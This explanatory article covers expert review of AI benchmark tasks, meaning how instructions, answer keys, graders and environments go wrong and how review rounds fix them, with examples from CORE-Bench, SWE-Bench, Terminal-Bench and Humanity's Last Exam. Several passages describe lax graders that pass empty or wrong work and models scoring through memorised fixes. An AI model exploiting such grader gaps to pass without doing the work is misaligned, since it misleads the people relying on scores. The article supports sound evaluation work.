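# Expert review of AI benchmark tasks: refining rubrics and finding faulty questions, answer keys and tests

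## What an evaluation task consists of and who makes it

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a rule for grading it, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Sometimes a model loses a point because the task is faulty. In CORE-Bench, for instance, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use other software) receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, and has to run the code and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the grading script once marked an agent's reply of "96.12" wrong when the stored answer was 96.124991…. The reply was right to two decimal places, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench tasks do not state how many digits an answer needs.

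The developers of CORE-Bench had taken some care over this. As they recount in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they ran every task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, which with three runs means the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. But where the three runs gave exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero, the interval shrinks to a point, and a rounded answer falls outside it. After going through the answers of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, the developers reversed the grades on 8 tasks and threw out a ninth whose dataset had vanished from the web. The model's score went from 78% to 95%. (Anthropic reports a rise from 42%, but the stretch from 42% to 78% came from a change of scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and runs it in a loop.)

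Expert review of benchmark tasks means finding and fixing faults of this kind. Task writers and the people who run models on the tasks do much of this before release, revising the tasks over several rounds. Reviewers apply the same methods when they audit benchmarks already in use.

Faults in evaluation tasks matter because people act on the scores. Evaluations help developers find safety problems before they deploy a model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, warns that weak benchmarks can misdirect research and leave policy without sound evidence. Scores also shape product claims and research investment (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), and practitioners use them to choose between models (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

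### The parts of a task

Buchanan and colleagues, who repaired Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, compare a task to a timed exam. The agent reads an instruction and works in an environment, which is the files and software it finds when it starts. The environment is usually inside a container, a sealed copy of a small computer system that each attempt starts afresh. The task also limits the agent's time, memory and processors. The agent cannot see the reference solution, a worked solution that the benchmark counts as correct, or the grader, which runs after the agent stops and decides whether it passed.

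In SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects, the instruction consists of a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces. The environment holds the project's code as it stood before the fix. The reference solution is a patch, a set of changes to that code, and the grader is a set of hidden tests. The new code must pass some tests that the old code fails and keep passing others that the old code already passes. Question-and-answer tasks have fewer parts, often just an instruction, sometimes with an image, and a reference answer.

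A task's budget of time and computing resources is easy to overlook. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, over half of all failed attempts ended at the time limit, and when Buchanan and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.4 more time, a gap of about 20 percentage points between two scaffolds mostly closed. One-hour and ten-hour versions of the same task therefore count as different tasks for scoring. *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026), a benchmark of 70 science and mathematics tasks, accordingly publishes its limits: one hour for the agent, one processor and about two gigabytes of memory.

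Graders come in three main kinds. The most common is the answer match, which compares the final answer with the reference answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks published by 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Exact matching is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if its form wasn't anticipated, such as a full name where the key has an abbreviation.

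Matching against a reference solution hardly works for program code, because a vast number of different programs do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave this reason for running the code instead and counting it as correct if it passes a set of tests. The tests alone then determine what counts as correct.

Open-ended responses, such as a derivation or a diagnosis from a scan, need a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a response either meets or does not. A language model usually judges each criterion. In COMPOSITE-STEM, 34 tasks use rubrics, 35 use exact matching and one uses both. Five language models vote on each criterion that calls for judgement, and the majority decides. The rubrics have between one and 40 criteria, with an average of 2.6. A rubric also needs a pass mark. In the research track of FrontierScience, an OpenAI benchmark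 that Waters and colleagues describe, a response needs 7 points out of 10, so it can pass with errors or omissions worth up to three points.

### When a task is valid

Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one whose grader passes every response that does what the instruction asks and fails all the rest. This definition fits all three kinds of grader. A grader can err by failing a response that satisfies the instruction (a false rejection) or by passing one that does not (a false acceptance).

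A task built on *vuls*, a program that scans computers for security flaws, shows the first. The instruction told the agent to use a directory name when it could not read an application's own name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample", because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, a step the instruction left out. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second from the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent acts as a customer-service assistant. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned nothing passed those tasks and scored 38% overall, more than an agent built on the model GPT-4o.

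Nobody can fully verify validity in this sense, because the definition covers every possible response, but a single counterexample refutes it. Two easy checks catch the worst cases by confirming that the reference solution passes and that an empty response fails. All 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired benchmark meet both conditions. The empty-response check would have exposed the τ-bench fault, but neither check would have caught the *vuls* fault, because the reference patch did exactly what the hidden test required. To find that fault, someone had to write a solution from the instruction alone.

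The definition also assumes that "satisfies the instruction" has a settled meaning. Under the practical test in Anthropic's guide, two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. If they would not, the set of satisfying responses is not clearly defined, and no grader can match it.

Zhu and colleagues use slightly different categories. "Outcome validity" is the agreement between real success and a positive grade, and "task validity" requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Their false negatives and false positives correspond roughly to false rejections and false acceptances. Construct validity is a broader concept, the degree to which a score supports claims about something abstract like "reasoning". A benchmark could lack construct validity even if every task were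 graded correctly, but one with many grading errors probably can't have it, because its scores are poor evidence for any claim.

### Task authors and evaluation developers

Two parties make a task. The task author, an expert in the field, writes the instruction and the reference answer or rubric. The evaluation developer, a person or team, builds the benchmark, runs models on the tasks and reports back to the authors. For COMPOSITE-STEM, the authors were mainly academic researchers, and the developer was the company Portex, whose staff tried the tasks on current models and sent the authors detailed records of the runs. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a similar arrangement for a coding benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every one. Inside Anthropic, a dedicated team owns the evaluation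 infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks.

Task authors can overlook missing information because they know the field well. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the critical decisions, apparently because the knowledge has become largely unconscious. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* gives a matching figure of about 30% recalled and adds that experts may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. These figures come from medical teaching and may not hold for benchmark writing, but the same mechanism seems to apply. An audit of Terminal-Bench that Anthropic describes found tasks that required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. An author who always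 saves scripts there could reread the instructions many times without noticing the omission.

An evaluation developer is more likely to notice the missing file path, having seen many graders break this way, but often cannot check the content. Some COMPOSITE-STEM tasks, for example, require interpreting chemical spectra or electron-microscope images. When a model's reading of a spectrum differs from the answer key, a software engineer cannot tell which is right.

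A fault can therefore remain even when each party does its own job properly. The author finds the instruction and the reference answer consistent because the same unstated assumption went into both. The developer confirms that the reference answer passes the grader. The fault is discovered only when someone else attempts the task as written and a subject expert then investigates why that attempt failed.

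During construction of a CORE-Bench task about the highest line in a plot, the code ran three times and gave the same answer each time. Several agents later failed the task with no visible mistake in their records. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran the script twice more and found that the answer varies from run to run. A latent error is a fault that stays unnoticed until a capable enough solver or a close enough reader reaches it. When CORE-Bench was new, the best agents scored around 20%, and many attempts failed because of conflicting software versions before the agent could produce a correct answer for the grader to reject.

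Drafting a rubric in one pass is therefore too unreliable. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), rubrics written by domain experts typically went through two or three rounds of review before they stabilised. In each round, software flagged possible problems and people decided what to do about them.

### Measures used in reviews and audits

Work on faulty tasks relies on a handful of statistics. The first concerns repeated attempts, since a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt passes, and pass@k the probability that at least one of k attempts does. To estimate pass@k for a task, an evaluation developer runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that pass, and computes

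pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no pass. With 10 attempts and 2 passes, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 67%, and on average it comes out too low, which is why *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, follows the longer formula.

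Precision and recall describe how well an audit finds faulty tasks. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty. When Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents audit 34 tasks from another collection, the agents flagged 14 and human reviewers confirmed 12, a precision of 86%. Recall is the share of all faulty tasks that the audit flags. Against the final list of repairs to Terminal-Bench, the same method had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which would correspond to 35 flagged tasks that included 20 of the 28 repaired ones. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the faults. The audit had helped produce the Terminal-Bench list, so its recall there measures agreement with the repairs more than independent discovery.

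Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Chance can produce a lot. Two reviewers who each flag a random tenth of the tasks will agree on 82% of them, mostly by both leaving a task alone. Kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In Buchanan and colleagues' study two AI auditors agreed on 79 of 89 tasks, or 89%. Chance agreement works out at about 51%, which gives a kappa of 0.77. Two reviewers who share a blind spot can still have a high kappa and both be wrong.

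Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree, such as those before and after a benchmark is repaired. If no models are tied, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moved. If two adjacent models out of five swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. ρ depends only on the order, so a repair that added ten points to every model's score would leave it at 1. Across 19 agents scored before and after the Terminal-Bench repairs, ρ was 0.958, although individual scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points.

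## How a task can be wrong and what that does to scores

A fault can be in a task's instruction, reference answer, grader or, in tasks for agents, environment. Its location determines what a reviewer has to change. Its effect on scores depends on whether the grader fails correct work (a false rejection) or passes wrong work (a false acceptance). Auditors use many lists of faults, and the table below merges several.

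| Part | Fault | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ambiguous: two fair readings, only one of which passes | False rejection |
| Instruction | Incomplete: omits something the grader requires | False rejection |
| Instruction | Misleading: points to the wrong file or behaviour | False rejection |
| Reference answer | Wrong | Both |
| Reference answer | Incomplete | Both |
| Reference answer | One of several valid answers | False rejection |
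| Grader | Too strict | False rejection |
| Grader | Too lax | False acceptance |
| Grader | Checks something else | Both |
| Environment | Missing tools | False rejection |
| Environment | Budget too tight | False rejection |
| Environment | Dependencies that change | Mostly false rejection |

### Faults in each part of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes all three kinds of faulty instruction in two benchmarks of scientific data analysis, ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench. One BIXBench question concerned the average density of certain sites on the genome, which could mean either the density over the whole genome or the mean of the chromosomes' densities. The two figures generally differ. Another question involved comparing gene activity in patients and controls. The reference program also adjusted for sex, which the instruction never mentioned, so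 a solver who followed the instruction exactly could get a different result. In ScienceAgentBench, one instruction named a data file recorded at 1000 Hz, but the reference solution read one recorded at 100 Hz.

An omission makes an instruction faulty only when the agent has no reasonable way to work out what is missing. Tu and colleagues count unstated methods, thresholds and adjustments that an agent couldn't discover by looking, but not details that it could, such as the names of columns in a data file. For software tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* similarly distinguishes requirements that an agent can't reasonably infer from ambiguity that it can resolve by studying nearby code. A reviewer who reads only the instruction will therefore tend to report too many gaps.

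An instruction can also give too much detail. Dan and colleagues report that one SWE-Bench Pro instruction named the block of code to change and the function containing it. A pass is weaker evidence of skill when the instruction gives such directions, though it isn't strictly a false acceptance, because the patch is still correct.

A wrong reference answer fails solvers who get the question right and passes those who make the same mistake as the question's author. An incomplete one can do the same on a smaller scale, by failing a full answer and passing a partial one. If a question has several valid answers but the key lists only one, a solver who gives a valid answer passes only if it is the one listed.

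Graders can be too strict about trivial details, as in the Stanford AI Lab's example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the grader rejected correct patches by accident. Every correct patch had to update an example configuration file, but the hidden tests came with their own change to that file, and the grading script could not apply it on top of the agent's edit. *Faster and Better?* (2026) discusses a robot task called *Place Shoe*, whose checker restricts which way the toe points, although the instruction covers only where the shoe should go.

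A grader that is too lax passes work that doesn't do the job. Another SWE-Bench Pro task involved adding a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from fetching them again. The hidden tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything passed. For *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, an author who hadn't written the tasks reviewed the first 138 and found similarly weak tests in 59 of them. Strengthening the tests raised the number of individual checks from 814 to 1,242 across the 135 tasks that remained.

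Some graders check the wrong thing. A ScienceAgentBench instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure, but the grading script searched the output for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent could pass by writing names but would fail if it followed the instruction. In the robot task *Select Painting*, the instruction is to grasp a painting, but the checker accepts a demonstration in which the robot presses a button.

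Environment faults mostly cause false rejections, because they prevent correct work from running. One SWE-Bench Pro test needed the program SoftHSM, which the container lacked. The test software skipped the test and the grader counted the skip as a failure, so no patch could pass. On Terminal-Bench, contributors set time and memory limits based on their own usage, and on some tasks even the reference solution hit the limit.

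Dependencies that change after release are harder to guard against, since a task can be valid at release and invalid a few months later without anyone editing it. Buchanan and colleagues found this problem in 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks they repaired. One of the 12, overfull-hbox, was unusual because the fault raised scores. A broken build of the environment left the grader with nothing to compare against, so it passed outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

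False rejections seem to be the more common error, at least in coding benchmarks built from existing projects. Of the 480 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped, 403 had the kinds of faults that fail correct solutions, and 56 had faults that make a task too easy or let incomplete work pass. However, more than half of the 403 needed only changes to grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary, and some of these faults may have caused few wrong grades. People are also more likely to find false rejections, because they investigate failures that look undeserved but usually don't examine undeserved passes.

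### Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that software engineers screened for unfair tests in 2024. Each task's instruction comes from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with an open-source Python project. Its hidden tests come from the pull request, the set of changes a developer made to resolve the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines two tasks in which the issue and the tests don't match.

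The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python project. Python programmers can annotate a variable with its type, as in `a: str = None`, where `str` means text. The user who filed the issue complained that pyreverse ignored these annotations and requested only that the diagram show the type.

The developer who fixed the issue put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name at the top of their file. A solver who sees only the issue has no particular reason to choose this name, or to write a separate function at all. If the name doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file, and the task counts as failed even if the solver's code draws the diagrams correctly.

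In sympy-18199, the tests check real behaviour, but more of it than the instruction describes. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue, the function missed it. For example, with a = 289 (17 × 17), n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, yet the function did not return 0.

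A solver can fix this with one extra check. The original pull request, however, resolved three issues, and one of its changes extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The benchmark's builders took the instruction from one issue and the tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's trials, models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

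Both tasks contain a specification bug, a mismatch between the instruction and what the grader requires. Running the reference patch and an empty patch through the grader would not reveal either bug. The natural fix for the pylint task is to change the tests, because the user who filed the issue has no interest in the name of an internal function. The sympy tests are reasonable for the full pull request, but the instruction omits two of the three things they cover, so the natural fix there is to add them.

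### Categories for exam questions and for agent tasks

The most detailed list of faults comes from an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each question into the problem, the final answer and the rationale, which is the question writer's worked explanation, and defines 19 kinds of defect.

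| Component | Defects |
|---|---|
| Problem (5) | Ambiguous or contradictory statement; false factual premise; missing information; conflict with accepted theory; notation errors that obscure the meaning |
| Rationale (10) | Unnecessary steps; circular reasoning; conflict with established facts; logical inconsistency; rules applied outside their domain; unjustified certainty; missing prerequisite; plausible reasoning with a subtle error; solution paths that disagree; notation errors |
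| Answer (4) | Incorrect; incomplete; vague or unverifiable; notation errors |

Over half of these defects have no direct effect on scores, because graders normally compare a model's final answer with the reference answer and ignore the rationale. A question with a faulty rationale but a correct reference answer therefore works as intended. A faulty rationale can still be a clue to other defects, so Zhai and colleagues send a question back for another review if its rationale contradicts the answer or relies on a hidden assumption.

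One of their examples of a wrong key concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next token (a word or part of a word), and a larger target model accepts the proposal t with probability

min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t)).

The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the target accepts every proposal. The original key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that graphics processors use slightly different routines for the two roles, which produce slightly different numbers. A model that answered 1 from the definition of the algorithm lost the point.

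In another of their examples, a condition went missing between the question and the worked solution. The question was how many disk operations a database needs to join two tables by a standard method. If the tables take up N_R and N_S pages and the memory holds B pages, the cost is

N_R + ⌈N_R / (B − 2)⌉ × N_S,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The question ruled out storing intermediate results. The original solution filtered the tables first and counted only the pages that remained, which ignores that restriction. With the full page counts the minimum is 465 operations. Zhai and colleagues label this a missing prerequisite in the rationale together with an incorrect answer. The BIXBench question about patients and controls has the opposite problem: there the reference program contained the adjustment for sex and the instruction left it out.

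Incorrect answers make up about 70% to 97% of the answer defects, depending on the subject. The types of problem defects vary more by subject. In computer science nearly all are notation errors, while in physics most are ambiguities or contradictions. The figures for rationales are harder to use because the third category is labeled as a conflict with established facts in the case studies but as missing information in the summary table.

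Tu and colleagues group their 14 categories for agent tasks by the files that make up a task: three cover the reference solution, five the grader, three the instruction and three the environment. Zhai and colleagues' list for Humanity's Last Exam has no entries for the grader or the environment, which account for eight of the 14. The exam's questions have no environment, and Zhai and colleagues take the comparison of answers for granted.

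Errors in the worked solution also matter more in agent tasks than in exam questions, where a faulty rationale is harmless as long as the answer key is right. The ScienceAgentBench grader compares an agent's output with that of a reference program, so an error in the program changes the score. In one task, the program calculated a deforestation rate incorrectly.

Tu and colleagues' list has no category specifically for tests that leave part of the job unchecked, though Dan and colleagues and OpenAI both include one. Most of the list's grader categories describe ways of failing good work, such as a judge that accepts only one method or a script that can't handle all valid formats. Another category, wrong numerical tolerances, covers errors that can fail good work or pass bad work.

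### A wrong answer or a vague question

When a question has two fair readings and the answer key fits only one, a reviewer could call the question vague or the answer wrong. Tu and colleagues classify such cases as faults in the instructions. They argue that reference programs usually come from existing code and are more complete than the instructions, where task writers tend to leave assumptions unstated. They fault the reference program only when it is wrong on any reading of the question. For example, one BIXBench reference program treated the gene FAM138A as protein-coding, which it is not.

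The rule for assigning blame affects the statistics. In experts' corrections to 17 BIXBench tasks, Tu and colleagues counted 21 faults in instructions and three in reference solutions. Zhai and colleagues mostly found more faults in answers than in questions. Among the mathematics questions that had not passed their first check, they judged over 92% of the problem statements valid but only about 60% of the answers. Mathematical questions tend to have a definite answer, which probably explains much of the difference, but some of it may come from how each group assigns blame. Under Tu and colleagues' rule, the speculative-decoding question might count as vague if its wording left open whether it was about the algorithm in theory or its behaviour on real hardware.

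In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI described tasks like sympy-18199 as having "wide tests". In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the instruction rather than the grader. The engineers and AI agents that reviewed the SWE-Bench Pro tasks also disagreed on some categories, and the engineers more often gave one task several labels. Buchanan and colleagues use a single category, "instruction–verification mismatch", for both kinds of fault, which seems the safest basis for comparing audits.

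Whether a fault is labeled a vague question or a wrong answer key makes no difference to the score, because correct work fails either way. The label matters when someone repairs the task. A reviewer who thinks the question is vague adds the missing condition and keeps the key, while one who thinks the key is wrong replaces it, so solvers who read the question as its author intended start to fail.

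### The arithmetic of faulty tasks

Let r be the share of tasks that reject correct work and w the share that accept wrong work. If a model passes a fraction a of the sound tasks, c of the tasks that reject correct work and b of the tasks that accept wrong work, its score is

S = (1 − r − w)a + rc + wb.

A task with a wrong key distorts scores in both ways, but the formula should count it only once. If the formula counts it under r, c includes the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

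When c and b are the same for every model, faulty tasks don't change the ranking. The score rises linearly with a, and every gap between models is multiplied by 1 − r − w. If a fifth of the tasks are faulty, a real difference of ten points appears as eight. Rankings change only if a weaker model gains more points over a stronger one on the faulty tasks than it loses on the sound ones.

Take r = 0.2 and w = 0. Model A passes 95% of the sound tasks and 5% of the faulty ones. Model B passes 90% of the sound tasks, but it has memorised some of the published fixes and passes 40% of the faulty ones. The scores are

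A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

B: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

Model B ranks first although it is worse at the work, because it loses four points on the sound tasks but gains seven on the faulty ones. With these pass rates, B ranks first whenever r, the share of faulty tasks, exceeds one in eight.

The numbers are invented but plausible. For r, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 137 of the 500 Humanity's Last Exam questions it covers. For c, agents passed five Terminal-Bench tasks in about 6% of attempts on average, and in no more than 15% on any one task. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks, the pass rate on each rose above 50%.

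There is also evidence of memorisation. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, so models may have seen the fixes during training. The tests for one task, django-14725, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly call for. While working on it, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Memorisation makes the most difference on broken tasks like django-14725, where skill alone isn't enough, because a capable model can work out most of the fix for a sound task by itself.

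Coding style, as well as memorisation, can make c differ between models. A model that tends to name and structure code like a project's maintainers will satisfy more of their unstated requirements and score higher, even if it hasn't seen the fix.

### Why faults matter most near the top of the scale

The share of failures that come from faulty tasks grows as models improve. In the table, r = 0.2, w = 0 and c = 0.05, and only the pass rate on sound tasks varies.

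| Pass rate on sound tasks | Score | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 49% | 37% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 95% | 77% | 83% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% |

Improving a model from the fourth row to the last removes four fifths of its real errors but raises its score by about three points. Raising its pass rate on the faulty tasks from 5% to 21% would add the same amount, with no improvement on the sound tasks. This kind of distortion is much less serious at lower scores. If two models pass 60% and 40% of the sound tasks, and the weaker one has memorised as many fixes as model B, they score 49% and 40%, so the stronger model still ranks first.

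False acceptances mainly inflate the scores of weak models. If a fifth of the tasks accept any answer and the rest are sound, a model that solves 30% of the sound tasks scores 44%, a gain of 14 points, while one that solves 95% scores 96%, a gain of one point. The extreme case is the τ-bench agent that returned nothing and scored 38%.

The Terminal-Bench repairs fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gained over seven points more than expected from the overall trend and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents, both below 40%, lost a little. Buchanan and colleagues had classed 19 of the 28 repaired tasks as hard, and agents that rarely solve hard tasks have little to gain when those tasks become solvable.

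A model's rank changed more on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark on which leading models score close to 100%. After reviewers removed or corrected its flawed questions, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Of roughly 30 invalid questions among the first 100, all but two were cases of faulty grading, like the rejected "$4.00".

A few remaining faults can decide the order of the top systems. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the best system failed four of the 642 tasks and the runner-up about six. Two undetected faults could produce that gap, and Dan and colleagues do not treat differences of this size as differences in capability.

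## Review rounds between task authors and evaluation developers

Task authors and evaluation developers can remove many of these faults before release by passing each task back and forth. The full loop has eight steps, but few teams carry out all of them and some change the order.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author's problem and source files | Instruction, and a reference answer or rubric | Mistakes the author notices while writing out the solution |
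| First check | The draft | A task that runs, or a list of gaps | Missing files, unstated formats, graders that reject the reference solution or reward empty work |
| Trial runs | A task that runs | Answers and trajectories from several models | Ambiguous or incomplete instructions, some wrong keys, tight budgets |
| Report to the author | Trajectories and grades | An account of where each model lost points | Single bad criteria that a total score hides |
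| Revision | The report | New wording, key or rubric | Other gaps the author notices while editing |
| Rerun | The revised task | New answers and grades | Faults that the revision left or created |
| Independent review | The task and its answer | A second expert's verdict and comments | Errors that the author and the models share |
| Sign-off or discard | All the verdicts | A released or abandoned task | Disputes that nobody can settle |

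### The draft and the first check

Writing out a full solution is the earliest test of a task. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions in April and May 2026. Contributors entered each question with its answer and later added a worked solution, which was not used in the evaluation but was meant to make them think through their derivations. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

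This exercise is less likely to reveal gaps in the instruction. The following task, which is invented, has three. A pharmacologist writes:

> A patient takes 100 mg of a drug every six hours. The drug's half-life is six hours. How much of the drug is in the body at the tenth dose?

The reference answer is 199.8. The body removes half of the drug between doses, so the amount in the body after the tenth dose is the sum of ten terms, 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which is 199.8 mg.

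Most of the first check needs no knowledge of the subject. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks, software checks the file layout and environment each time an author saves a new version of a task, and confirms that the reference solution passes every test. Human reviewers see only the tasks that pass. *SkillsBench* (2026) also requires reference solutions to pass every test, and it screens the instructions for AI-written text.

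Developers can test a grader with bad work as well as good. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each grader in *EVOCOWORK*, a benchmark of 240 office tasks, three outputs: the reference files, an empty folder, and files with the right names but corrupt contents. Every reference solution earned full marks. But 22 graders, 15 on spreadsheet tasks and seven on document tasks, also gave the empty folder some credit, though never more than a quarter of the marks. On six of the document tasks, the empty folder earned a tenth of the marks because the input files were unchanged, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing.

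A language model can also do part of the first check. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a review agent reads each draft and returns a verdict, comments and suggested revisions. Task authors revise and resubmit, and only tasks that the agent rates "Accept" or "Strong Accept" go on to two human reviewers. This saves the reviewers time, but they never see sound tasks that the agent rejects.

The first check of the invented task finds the fault familiar from CORE-Bench. The instruction specifies neither units nor rounding, so an exact-match grader would reject "200". The developer can point this out without knowing any pharmacology. After round one the task reads:

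> A patient takes 100 mg of a drug every six hours. The drug's half-life is six hours. How much of the drug is in the body at the tenth dose? Answer in milligrams, to the nearest whole number.

The reference answer is now 200.

### Trial runs, revision and rerun

In the Leipzig project, five current models attempted each question once, and two language models compared the five answers with the contributor's. A question could go forward only if at most three of the five models got it right. Many contributors kept revising questions that had met this condition, because they had learned from the models' replies that there was a problem with the wording or sometimes with the answer.

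Even without the models' replies, reviewers can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which answer keys to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, selected the exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and checked them against the original exam papers. Two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong keys. Most of the other selected questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

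Incomplete instructions are hard to spot from pass rates. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which builds coding benchmarks automatically, three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts on a random sample of tasks. They judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description omitted details in the original patch. The system's quality checks rely on models' pass rates, so they miss an omission that lowers every model's pass rate by the same amount. To find such an omission, the task author needs to see what the models did.

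Suppose that three models now attempt the invented task. One answers 200 and the other two answer 100. The trajectories show that those two calculated the amount just before the tenth dose, which is a fair reading of "at the tenth dose". After round two the task reads:

> A patient takes 100 mg of a drug every six hours. The drug's half-life is six hours. How much of the drug is in the body immediately after the tenth dose? Answer in milligrams, to the nearest whole number.

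Rerunning the models confirms that all three now answer 200. The rerun is necessary because a change to one part of a task can break another. If the author had settled the ambiguity by writing "immediately before" and kept the old key, the wording would have been clear but the answer key would have been wrong. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) requires reviewers to attach each finding to the stage of construction that caused it. The task then goes back to that stage, and every later check that the change could affect runs again.

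Revision can also mean changing the rubric. When the software flagged a criterion, experts on *Office Comprehension Benchmark* could keep it if the flag was a false alarm, reword it, split it, merge it with others or delete it. A second reviewer then reran the software on the new rubric.

Developers can also send an expert's grades back for review. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), which covers five clinical tasks, used three models as graders alongside a clinician. When at least two models disagreed with the clinician on a criterion, the clinician reconsidered the grade and made the final decision. This catches careless mistakes, and repeated disagreement may also mean that the criterion is unclear.

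### What COMPOSITE-STEM's authors saw

COMPOSITE-STEM describes the exchange between task authors and developers in detail. Its 20 named contributors wrote 20 tasks in physics, 23 in chemistry, 20 in biology and seven in mathematics. They worked on a web platform, the Portex Datalab, where they could write a task's instruction, attach reference files and list weighted criteria.

According to Waters and colleagues, task authors could also see the outcomes and failure patterns of frontier models in near real time while they were still editing a task. They used these results to judge whether the task was clear and whether it separated strong models from weak ones. An author who rewrote an ambiguous sentence could quickly check whether the models still misread it.

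Portex staff sent back reports that included the files and error messages from each run. One screen showed the model's steps, the judges' votes and the outcome of every criterion. An author could see, for example, that a response had lost points on only one criterion and that the judges had split three to two over it. On calls, staff and authors also clarified what the grading was meant to reward and looked for specification bugs.

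One of the chemistry tasks shows why it is worth sending the steps along with the answers. The task is to count the hydrogen atoms in a molecule written as a very long SMILES code. In the published runs, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a standard chemistry program and answered 350, which matches the key. GPT-5.4 failed to install one, wrote its own program to read the code and answered 399. An author who saw only the two answers might wonder whether the key was right, but the steps show that 350 came from a standard program, which is a good reason to trust the key.

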